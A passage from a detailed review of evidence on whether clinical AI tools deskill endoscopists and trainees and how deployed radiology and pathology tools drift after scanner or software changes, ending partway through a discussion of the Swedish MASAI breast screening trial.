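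Commentators nevertheless treated the finding as fairly settled. Omer Ahmad, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills*, the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". Budzyń and colleagues concluded that exposure to AI might reduce detection, but when discussing their results they wrote that it had.

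### Detection was low with the tool too

On days when the tool was on, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That was also lower than their rate of 28.4% without the tool a few months earlier.

If the endoscopists had only become worse at spotting growths, the tool should have made up for much of the loss, because it marks growths that the doctor overlooks. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product raised detection by about a fifth, which would take the original 28.4% to about 34%. The rate with the tool was only 25.3%, which suggests that something else had changed. The endoscopists may have become less thorough with the camera, with or without the tool, so that fewer growths reached the screen, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

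The second explanation is that the patients changed and the endoscopists remained as skilled as before. If they would find adenomas in 22.4% of the new patients without the tool, raising that rate by a fifth gives about 27% with the tool, close to what the centres recorded.

Both readings are uncertain because the differences could be due to chance. An approximate calculation from the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.2 for both the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% and the gap between 25.3% and 22.4%, so neither is statistically significant. The adjusted analysis by Budzyń and colleagues also found no significant difference between colonoscopies with AI and those done before it was introduced. The true rate with the tool could have been as high as the old unaided rate, which would fit lost skill better, or no higher than the new unaided rate.

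The patients changed to some extent. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people off their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. However, the count excludes screening colonoscopies, which the centres had stopped doing, so their total workload may have grown much less than the count did.

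The change in patients is probably the more serious problem. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was under 60, but people from a waiting list can differ in other ways, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks such differences probably still affect the result, and points out that nobody reported how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which would have shown whether they had started to hurry.

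Randomisation does not solve this, because it began only when the tool arrived. It makes the days with AI comparable to the days without it in the same months, but makes neither comparable to the previous autumn. To compare the two periods, the researchers would have needed similar Polish clinics that had no AI in either one. If detection had fallen there too, the tool would not have been the cause.

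If using the tool did erode endoscopists' skill, the evidence for the tool is also weaker. The tool seems to have raised detection by about three percentage points compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but detection with it was still about three points lower than in the months before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in the unaided group had already lost skill by using it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those endoscopists had used AI.

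### Lost ability or reduced effort

Even if the tool caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Each did an average of about 39 AI-assisted diagnostic colonoscopies in the period Budzyń and colleagues analysed, and perhaps ten more in the familiarisation period. Nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies in those months were still unaided. Bainbridge argued that skills fade when people stop practising, but these doctors were practising on every day that the tool was off.

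A change in effort or habit is more plausible over three months. Osmani raised this possibility, and Budzyń and colleagues also propose an explanation based mostly on effort. They suggest that people who rely on AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less when watching colonoscopy video with AI. The experiment measured behaviour with the tool on, but the habit of looking around less could persist when it is off.

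A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whether the doctor has lost skill or only relaxed. The difference matters for control, though, because a doctor who has only relaxed does not need retraining. Researchers could tell which had happened by asking endoscopists to find growths in recorded videos before and after a period with the tool. All of them would see the same footage and know they were being tested. If they did as well the second time, their skill would be intact and the problem would lie in how they worked in the clinic.

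Clearer evidence of lost ability comes from accounting. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Scientific American reports. That is much longer than three months, and the accountants had apparently stopped doing those tasks themselves.

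Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI is taken away. Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three series, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, because the Norwegian registry records this figure without waiting for a pathologist.

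| Endoscopists | What they had to find | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Pedersen: 6 experienced | A growth of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI had gone |
| Pedersen: 7 less experienced | A growth of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI had gone |

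The experienced Norwegians did about as well after the tool was taken away as they had before it was introduced. Three of the six improved and three got worse. However, the 95% interval for the group runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. The figures also exclude growths under 5 mm, so a loss confined to those would not appear. The tool did not improve these doctors' results while it was on. They may have mostly ignored it, in which case they had no chance to become dependent on it.

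Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any drop in unaided detection may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using the tool, which would fit reduced effort better than lost ability. But the Norwegian endoscopists did no unaided colonoscopies during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided detection fell and recovered or never fell.

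### Three years in Japan

A Japanese study is a better test of this idea because its endoscopists kept using AI throughout. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's endoscopy rooms had an AI tool, and patients were divided equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. They excluded examinations by novices.

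They tracked detection over time with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises with each success and falls with each failure. In a simple version with a 25% target, the score gains 0.75 each time the doctor finds an adenoma during a colonoscopy and loses 0.25 each time the doctor doesn't. A doctor who detects adenomas in exactly 25% of patients stays level in the long run. At 35%, the score rises by 10 for every 100 patients. If skill faded, the plotted score would flatten or turn downwards.

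Okumura and colleagues concluded that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the tool arrived maintained a higher rate, and their curves became steeper. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

The result for the stronger endoscopists is more convincing, because they kept up their rate even though regression to the mean should have pulled it down. In the weaker group, regression to the mean would raise the rate, so an unchanged curve could hide a small loss of skill.

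As Pedersen and colleagues point out, endoscopists could also have improved through ordinary learning over three years, which could have masked some harm caused by the tool. The centre had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Still, these doctors alternated between working with and without AI for much longer than the Polish ones did. If alternating were enough to reduce unaided detection by six points, some decline should probably have appeared in Japan, so the Polish result looks less general than the headlines suggested.

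The study also led to an exchange of letters about whether the tool distracts endoscopists from serious disease. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that endoscopists had found more large adenomas and cancers in the rooms without AI, where the reported rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. They suggested that the tool draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones, and that a higher adenoma detection rate might then no longer predict fewer cancers later.

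In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so an endoscopist would hardly need AI to see them. The team thought it more likely that the patients in the two groups differed in ways the matching had missed. It also found no significant difference in overall detection of advanced growths, which was 4.7% without AI and 4.1% with it.

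The percentages in this exchange exaggerate the gap. The reply gives rates of 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, but 79 and 72 out of 2,356 patients are 3.4% and 3.1%. The published rates make sense if they are shares of all the growths endoscopists removed, roughly 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it. A tool that finds many more small growths lowers the share that are dangerous, even if doctors miss no dangerous ones. Counted per patient, high-grade adenomas were about equally common in the two groups. The difference in cancers remains, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 31 to 16 about one time in 25.

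None of this is direct evidence about deskilling, since both letters compare work with AI to work without it over the same three years. The reply suggests that endoscopists may have learned from the tool and then searched better without it, which would be the opposite of deskilling. The study can't show whether they did, because everyone worked in rooms with and without the tool.

### Larger gains with the tool on

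The largest recent study of AI in colonoscopy, which covered about 334,000 procedures at hospitals for US veterans, does not settle the question either. Calafiore (2026) summarises the results in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI devices, and went from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The gain did not depend on the endoscopist's specialty, sex or years since qualifying.

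These comparison facilities, which the Polish study lacked, make it much more likely that the devices caused the improvement. But the researchers measured that improvement at facilities where the devices were available, and did not test the endoscopists after taking the devices away. The endoscopists' ability to find adenomas without the devices could therefore have improved, stayed the same or declined.

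### Learners who start with the tool

A trainee who has always worked with a tool has no earlier unaided performance to compare against. To detect a failure to acquire skill, researchers have to compare the unaided performance of trainees who learned with the tool and those who learned without it.

In *Upskilling or deskilling* (2025), a study of AI-supported training in radiology, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues asked eight trainee radiologists in Brescia, Italy, to score lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. The trainees scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with the AI's score available at the click of a button, and 50 with it always on the screen. When they had a choice, they asked for the AI's score 70% of the time. The study did not measure what happened to their skill after the AI was taken away.

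The trainees made smaller errors with AI and agreed with one another more. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 when the AI's score was always visible. But people who all see the same suggestion tend to agree more whether or not they have learned anything. The trainees never took a second test without AI, so the study measures how well they performed with help.

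Savardi and colleagues measured how far trainees deferred to an AI when it was wrong, though they call this resilience to deskilling. When the AI was wrong by between two and three points, the trainees' errors grew almost in step with the AI's. When it was wrong by more than three, they followed it less closely but were still off by nearly three points on average, above the researchers' limit of two for an acceptable error. The trainees seem to have noticed the AI's large errors but missed its moderate ones.

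One colonoscopy study did test trainees after the tool was taken away, and its result favours training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six then did 1,000 colonoscopies each with no AI. Those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more of the flat growths called sessile lesions, in 12.5% of patients against 7.1%.

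The researchers suggest that trainees learned good habits from the tool. Trainees may have had to inspect the bowel wall more carefully because of its frequent false alarms, and those who had trained with AI seemed to take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though that time was missing for 38% of patients. This is the opposite of the usual worry, and it is plausible because a trainee who has to check every box the tool draws gets immediate practice in telling growths from harmless folds.

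But the comparison is between six people, however many patients they examined. Nobody assigned them to a method at random, and they had different mentors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite other research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If endoscopists with the same training typically differ from their group's average by about five points, two groups of three would differ by at least this much about one time in five by chance.

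The less experienced Norwegians improved while using the tool but lost most of that improvement when it was removed. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, almost none of the improvement from the first phase to the last remained. Those phases were about 17 months apart on average. One might expect trainees to improve over that time anyway, so the tool could have slowed their learning, or they could have reached their usual level before the study began. The study can't show which, because all of them used the tool.

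Other trials show only that trainees benefit from AI while using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 review that pools such trials, compares colonoscopies with and without AI but does not measure how trainees perform after learning with it. Calafiore reports that an editorial published with the veterans' study warned that a device could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the device is removed. A training programme's rising detection rate would not reveal this lack of skill while trainees were still using the device.

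The clearest randomised evidence on learning comes from software engineering. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task, according to Scientific American. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

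This last result is the most relevant to control, because a person who oversees a tool has to find its errors. The experiment shows that people can complete work with AI and learn less from it, but it differs from medical training in important ways. The assistant could write the code for the engineers, whereas a tool that marks a growth leaves the doctor to judge and remove it. The quiz also followed a single task, while a trainee radiologist reads thousands of scans with a supervisor's corrections, which may make up for the lost learning or compound it.

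Other experiments, including those in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), suggest that learners with AI may also try less hard. This reduced effort could keep them from developing skill, because someone who gives up on hard cases gets less practice at them. Unlike an experienced endoscopist who relaxes for three months, a trainee may have no earlier skills to return to.

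### What clinicians fear

In a survey of US health-care workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too heavily on AI, according to Scientific American. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey about AI for doctors who advise ambulance crews remotely, one respondent wrote that AI "makes tele-emergency physicians lazy and causes them to lose skills", and another feared that doctors would lose their gut feeling. Some endoscopists in the veterans' study also worried about over-reliance and about whether new doctors would learn to recognise growths, although 77% of respondents supported using the devices.

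These are opinions about a risk, and people may be poor judges of how a tool has affected their own work. In the same veterans' survey, 40% of respondents thought the device had made no difference to their detection rate. Some of them may have been right, but an average gain of four points means finding an adenoma in one more patient out of every 25, which is hard to notice from day to day. A loss would be even harder to notice, because nobody would tell the endoscopist which patients had adenomas that were missed. If an endoscopist's unaided rate fell by six points, as in Poland, about one more patient in 17 would go home with an undetected adenoma.

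## How deployed tools change and whether anyone notices

A radiologist who keeps all their skills can still lose control of a tool if it changes and they go on trusting it as before. Researchers use the term "drift" for changes in how a deployed tool performs and in how its users rely on it.

### Four sources of drift

Drift can start with a change in the patients. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 100 of whom had cancer, the tool missed a cancer in one in 892 of the women it left unmarked. Suppose the programme begins to invite older women, and 200 in 10,000 now have cancer. The tool still marks 90% of cancers and a tenth of healthy women, so its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before. But it now misses 20 cancers among 8,840 unmarked women, or one in 442. An unmarked woman is about twice as likely to have cancer as before, although her mammogram looks no different.

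When a hospital replaces a scanner, alters its settings or installs an update, the images can change, and the tool may then give the same tissue a different score.

The manufacturer may also release a new version of the tool, and regulators are making this easier. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration published final recommendations on plans for future changes in December 2024. A manufacturer with such a plan can update its product without seeking approval again if it has described how it will collect data and retrain the software, and has set up a way to monitor quality in real use.

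Users can change too, even if the software and the patients stay the same. They may check a tool's output less as they grow used to it, or learn where it is weak and check more carefully there.

### How a fixed threshold magnifies a small shift

Nearly all women who are screened are healthy. Most of them score well below the tool's threshold, but many score only slightly below it, so a small rise in everyone's score can move a large number of healthy women above the threshold.

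Suppose a tool scores women from 0 to 100 and flags anyone at 40 or above. Scores in each group follow a bell curve, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 for healthy women, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15 for women with cancer. A new X-ray machine then shifts every score by five points.

| Change in every score | Healthy women flagged, of 9,900 | Women with cancer flagged, of 100 | All women flagged |
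|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 91 | 3.2% |
| Up 5 points | 661 | 95 | 7.6% |
| Down 5 points | 61 | 84 | 1.5% |

The tool separates the two groups equally well in all three rows, because each shift moves everyone's score by the same amount. Accuracy measures that ignore the threshold would therefore show no change. The upward shift almost triples the number of healthy women flagged, and users would probably complain about that. With the downward shift, the tool misses seven more cancers but raises fewer false alarms, so users might welcome it.

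### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in Aberdeen found a real shift of this kind when they tested Mia, a commercial breast screening tool, on the records of 55,916 women screened in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Mia analysed the mammograms after doctors had already made their decisions, so its "recall rate" is the share of women it would have called back if it had been deciding alone. The manufacturer recommends using Mia alongside human readers.

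The manufacturer had trained and tested the tool on several makes of X-ray machine, including an older model from the company that made the Scottish machines, but had not evaluated it on the model used in Scotland. At the preset threshold it came with, the tool would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the main test set. The screening service had recalled about 5%.

The manufacturer then calculated a new threshold from a sample of local mammograms, including 200 confirmed cancers. When the researchers plotted the results by month, the recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four machines. Information stored with the images showed that each jump followed an upgrade to that machine's software, while Mia had not changed. Mia's monthly recall rate rose roughly threefold, from between 8% and 13% before the upgrades to between 24% and 39% after them.

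The staggered dates make this strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible, because a change in the women attending, or in the season, would have affected all the machines at once. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in about the same range, so nobody at the clinic had reason to think the images had changed in a way that mattered.

Setting a higher threshold for images taken after the upgrade than for those taken before it lowered the overall recall rate to 13.0%. Sensitivity to the cancers that screening had found fell from 98.3% to 91.4%, still above the first reader's 86.1%. But the tool would have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader did.

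Recalibration also takes time. This service found about 150 cancers a year, so collecting 200 after an upgrade would take about 16 months. The researchers had to add 35 cancer cases to set the later threshold because so few women with cancer had been screened since the upgrade. A clinic already using the tool would have had to switch it off or use the wrong threshold while it waited for enough cases.

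### The same score on different machines

A Swiss screening programme discovered that one AI tool's scores were not comparable across mammography machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the tool retrospectively on 22,673 mammograms from six sites. The median score out of 100 was 10 on a Siemens machine, 8 on a GE machine and 3 on a Philips machine. The programme and its radiologists had not known about these differences, although the manufacturer had licensed the tool for all three.

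The best single threshold for the whole programme was 23. It flagged 23.5% of the women screened on the Siemens machine but only 5.0% of those screened on the Philips. Of the 35 women with cancer screened on the Philips machine, it flagged 23, a sensitivity of about 66%, barely above the break-even level in the earlier worked example. With the Philips threshold lowered to 16, the tool flagged 27 of them. Changing the threshold could not fix the underlying problem, which was that the tool's scores separated women with cancer from the rest less well on the Philips machine. Blum and colleagues suspect that the tool was trained on too few images from that machine, and they raise the option of not using the tool on it.

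These numbers are small, and the researchers chose the thresholds and tested them on the same women, which makes the results look better than they should. The comparison with radiologists is also biased against the tool, because most of the cancers are in the data only because radiologists found them. The difference in scores is much more certain, and was still about ten points after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics.

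Cancers typically scored 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips. A radiologist who reads images from several sites and is used to Siemens scores could easily take a 28 as reassurance. The same mistake could happen at a single site after it buys a new machine, and one of the Swiss sites bought one during the study.

Changing equipment does not always cause problems. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports consistent results for an AI system in a UK region with three makes of scanner, with sensitivity between 76.9% and 79.9% and specificity between 89.2% and 89.9%. But a hospital cannot tell beforehand whether a change will cause problems. In Aberdeen, the manufacturer and model were not enough to predict the scores, because the software version also mattered.

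### New versions of the same tool

A new version is usually meant to be an improvement, and in Norway one did perform better on average. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, the manufacturer calibrates the scale so that roughly equal numbers of examinations receive each score. A 10 therefore places an examination in roughly the most suspicious tenth.

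Both versions scored the same 117,709 examinations from 2009 to 2018.

| Group | Scored 10 by version 1.7 | Scored 10 by version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 women recalled who had no cancer | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |
| All examinations | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

Many individual scores changed in ways the totals don't show. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had rated the mammogram as at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it, so the total with that score barely changed. If a radiologist had spent two years learning which cancers version 1.7 tended to underrate, part of that knowledge would now be out of date, and nothing on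 the screen would show which part.

The upgrade also cut the number of screen-detected cancers scoring below 10 from 95 to 48. That makes the tool's misses rarer, which is good for patients, but people are least likely to catch rare errors. Larsen and colleagues did not study radiologists using either version, so they could not say how the upgrade would affect recalls. A large Swedish trial used version 1.7, and its results may not hold for the version on sale since December 2024.

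UK researchers found a quick way to compare versions of a tool using PERFORMS, a test of difficult mammograms with known outcomes that British screening readers take regularly. They ran two successive versions of Lunit's mammography tool on ten PERFORMS test sets, 600 cases in all. The area under the curve, which measures how well scores separate cancers from other cases (1 is perfect), was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer, a difference that could easily be chance. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared, was 87.4% for the older version and 88.2% for the newer. The more than 1,200 people who had taken the same tests averaged 79.0%.

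A test like this takes days, whereas waiting for interval cancers takes years. It can catch a bad update before it reaches patients. But it would not detect the Aberdeen problem, because the test images stay the same when a clinic upgrades its machines. It also measures only the software, so it cannot detect a change in the people using it.

### Scanners and stains in pathology

Drift can begin at more points in pathology, because laboratory staff must preserve, slice, stain and scan a tissue sample before software can analyse it, and each step affects the colours and textures in the image. A pathologist adjusts to a slightly paler slide without thinking about it, but software works from the recorded colours and may not adjust.

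Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that differences in any of these steps can make a tool less accurate when it moves between laboratories. Developers can adjust image colours to a common standard, which helps with differences in appearance but not in the mix of diseases. Results can be uneven, as in Rosbach's experiment, where the tumour-cell software made substantial errors on about half of the images.

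Yousef and colleagues want laboratories to assess every change of scanner, stain, software or model, and to retest the tool where the change warrants it. Their article is a perspective and does not measure how much accuracy a tool loses with a new stain or scanner. They cite research in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but point out that these came from many fields and provide little evidence of how often pathology tools will get worse.

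### Do readers agree with a tool more over time?

People who gradually come to defer to a tool should accept its output more often as the months pass. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for this at two NHS trusts. Four people at each trust reviewed chest X-rays that one of two commercial tools had already analysed, and accepted or rejected the tool's findings. Each person reviewed 18 cases per session, in ten sessions over three months. The tools did not change during that time.

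At one trust, agreement stayed at about 72%. At the other, it rose. The fitted model was:

log(odds of agreeing) = 0.832 + 0.074 × session number

Agreement rose from about 71% in the first session to about 83% in the tenth. The readers whose agreement rose were doctors late in their specialist training, who fitted the reviews around clinical work and on-call duties. Readers at the other trust were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside for the reviews. The contrast fits the theory that people check less when other tasks compete for their attention.

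This evidence is still thin. With only four readers at each trust, one person can produce a trend. When the researchers charted the four separately, one was agreeing with the tool more over time and another less, but both changes were within the range expected by chance. Nobody established which X-rays the tools had got right, so the readers could have been learning, correctly, to trust a good tool. The reviews had no effect on patients, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

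Records from working clinics would be much better evidence, since they could cover thousands of decisions by each radiologist. No published records appear to track how often radiologists agree with AI over months of routine use. Such data may exist, since Luis and colleagues mention a monitoring scheme at Unilabs, a diagnostics company, designed to track how readers interact with its tools. Overall agreement rates are easier to find, but they can't show whether agreement was rising. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, for example, reports that radiologists in Moscow agreed with a tool in 79.2% of 8,406 responses.

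In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which reports interviews about chest X-ray software, one radiologist said that users learn where the tool often goes wrong and recheck those findings more carefully. Another said that "over time, you become more accepting" and can balance how you use it. Both habits are sensible while the tool stays the same, but *Is a score enough?* points out that radiologists' sense of what a score means will lag behind a tool that keeps changing.

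### Why one reader cannot see drift

In the earlier example, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year encounters about five cancers that the tool has missed. If the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the number rises to about ten. That is about one more missed cancer every ten weeks, and each appears to the radiologist as an ordinary unmarked mammogram. If the radiologist misses it too, the cancer may be diagnosed a year or two later at another hospital.

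Even a radiologist who learned of every miss immediately would struggle to tell whether a tool had got worse. A tool that averages five missed cancers a year will miss ten or more in about 3% of years by chance, so ten misses would be a reasonable threshold for raising the alarm. But a tool that had become twice as bad would reach that threshold in only about half of all years. The decline would become clear only if someone pooled the results. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, it would mean 200 missed cancers instead of 100, too large a difference to put down to chance.

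People can fail to notice even large changes in a tool. Some of the mammogram readers in Alberdi's study didn't notice when the old software missed twice its usual share of cancers. A large increase in false marks is easier to notice, so a shift like the one in Aberdeen would probably have drawn complaints within weeks, while a shift of the same size toward too few marks might have gone on for years.

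### Labels made with the tool's help

To check a tool's accuracy, hospitals need a record of the right answers, and the easiest to get is the radiologists' own reports. But if radiologists could see the tool's marks when they wrote those reports, the tool has influenced the answers used to judge it. If the tool misses a cancer and the radiologist then overlooks it too, the woman is recorded as healthy, and the check counts the tool's miss as a correct result.

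In the earlier example, readers find 95% of the cancers that the tool flags and a smaller share of the rest. The tool's apparent sensitivity is the number of flagged cancers they report divided by the total number of cancers they report.

| Share of unflagged cancers that readers find | Apparent sensitivity when the true figure is 90% | Apparent sensitivity when the true figure is 60% | Apparent fall |
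|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92% | 66% | 26 points |
| 40% | 96% | 78% | 17 points |
| 20% | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | None |

The true fall is 30 points in every row. The more readers defer, the less of this fall the hospital can see, and if they defer completely, the tool appears perfect however bad it becomes. Interval cancers eventually reveal the misses, but this can take two years or more. The damage can last even longer if a manufacturer retrains the tool on these readers' reports, because the cancers it missed become examples of healthy tissue.

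An experiment published in November 2026 shows how much a verdict on a tool can depend on the answers used to judge it. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. They had trained the AI on labels from a public collection of X-rays. Measured against that collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain.

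A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same X-rays without seeing the labels, and found 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the borderline X-rays, where the AI moved students towards the collection's label. No one can tell whether that made the students more correct or only more consistent with the collection. The panel also saw arthritis on two X-rays where both the AI's answer and the original label were "no arthritis". Students had agreed with the AI on these 51 times, and all those answers counted as correct under the original labels.

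The experiment by Baltay and colleagues supports the worry about drift only indirectly, because people had labeled the collection without this AI and the experiment did not follow a tool over time. It found no sign that the AI had copied the collection's mistakes in particular. The panel was not clearly a better judge either, since its three members often disagreed before they met to settle the grades. The problem would probably be worse in a clinic where the tool helps to produce the labels.

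### What monitoring has found

The most detailed account of monitoring in daily practice comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that its radiology department built for itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, measure them or improve images. The team began releasing the algorithms in 2019 but started monitoring them in earnest only in 2024. Until then, it often learned of a problem when a radiologist complained that a result was missing.

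The team now tracks how often each algorithm runs, how often it fails, and whether the scanners, settings and patients resemble those it was developed for. For four algorithms, it also records whether radiologists accept the output, reject it or send it back for correction. Automatic alerts go out daily, staff look at trends weekly, and every algorithm has an annual review that includes its users' opinions.

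Two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the system no longer recognised the scans it was supposed to send. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing on a new kind of CT scanner. These failures seemed unrelated when staff reported them. Only the annual review showed that the new scanners' larger images and thinner slices had caused them all. The team then stopped sending such images to the algorithm while building a new version.

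Cook and colleagues do not report how much money or staff time the monitoring takes. They do report that when the algorithm failed to produce an outline, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare an artery scan, compared with 19 minutes when it produced one.

Nearly every item on this list is a failure that produces no result. An algorithm whose results get worse but remain plausible is harder to catch, and the team relies largely on people to notice and report the errors. The team also keeps the specialists' corrected outlines for three algorithms and can measure accuracy against them. If the specialists have begun to correct less, that comparison will overstate the algorithm's accuracy.

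Hospitals can also monitor a tool's scores without knowing which patients are ill. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, all employees of the tool's maker, compared the distribution of scores at four American centres with a reference distribution. They found a close match, with correlations of at least 0.975. A check like this should reveal a jump like the one in Aberdeen within weeks. It would have missed the changes in scores for the Norwegian interval cancers, because almost as many cases rose to the top score as fell from it. When the distribution does shift, someone still has to find out whether the tool or the mix of patients has changed.

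Official bodies urge hospitals to monitor their tools but offer little guidance on how to do it, according to *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the field. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. Luis and colleagues tested a purpose-built monitoring platform that kept its raw data for 30 days, and it had deleted the second trust's records of images and AI scores before they came to extract them.

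## Trials and large rollouts in breast screening

Hospitals that monitor a tool learn how it behaves, but not whether their patients would have done better without it. To learn that, researchers need to compare patients whose doctors used the tool with patients whose doctors did not, or compare readings of the same images with and without the tool. Breast screening now has several such comparisons, covering more than 600,000 women. If radiologists deferred to the tool so much that it did more harm than good, they should find fewer cancers at screening, or more women should develop interval cancers afterwards.

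### The Swedish randomised trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the most important of these studies because it was randomised. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden either to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Of the 16 radiologists who read the mammograms, 14 had more than five years' experience, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026).

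In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination with a low or intermediate score (about 90% of them), and two read each one with a high score. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas, but they still decided whether to recall a woman.

The researchers wanted the software to influence that decision. Imaging Technology News (2025) quotes them as saying they showed radiologists the scores "to introduce a beneficial bias". A low score might make a radiologist less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score might make them less likely to overlook a cancer. This is the rational form of deference described earlier.

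The radiologists often overruled the software's most urgent warning. In an early analysis, the software labelled 1.2% of examinations as extra high risk, and these contained 55.7% of the cancers found in the AI group, as Springer Medicine reports. The published rates imply that about 490 women had this label. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, 136 of whom had cancer, and did not recall the other three in five or so.

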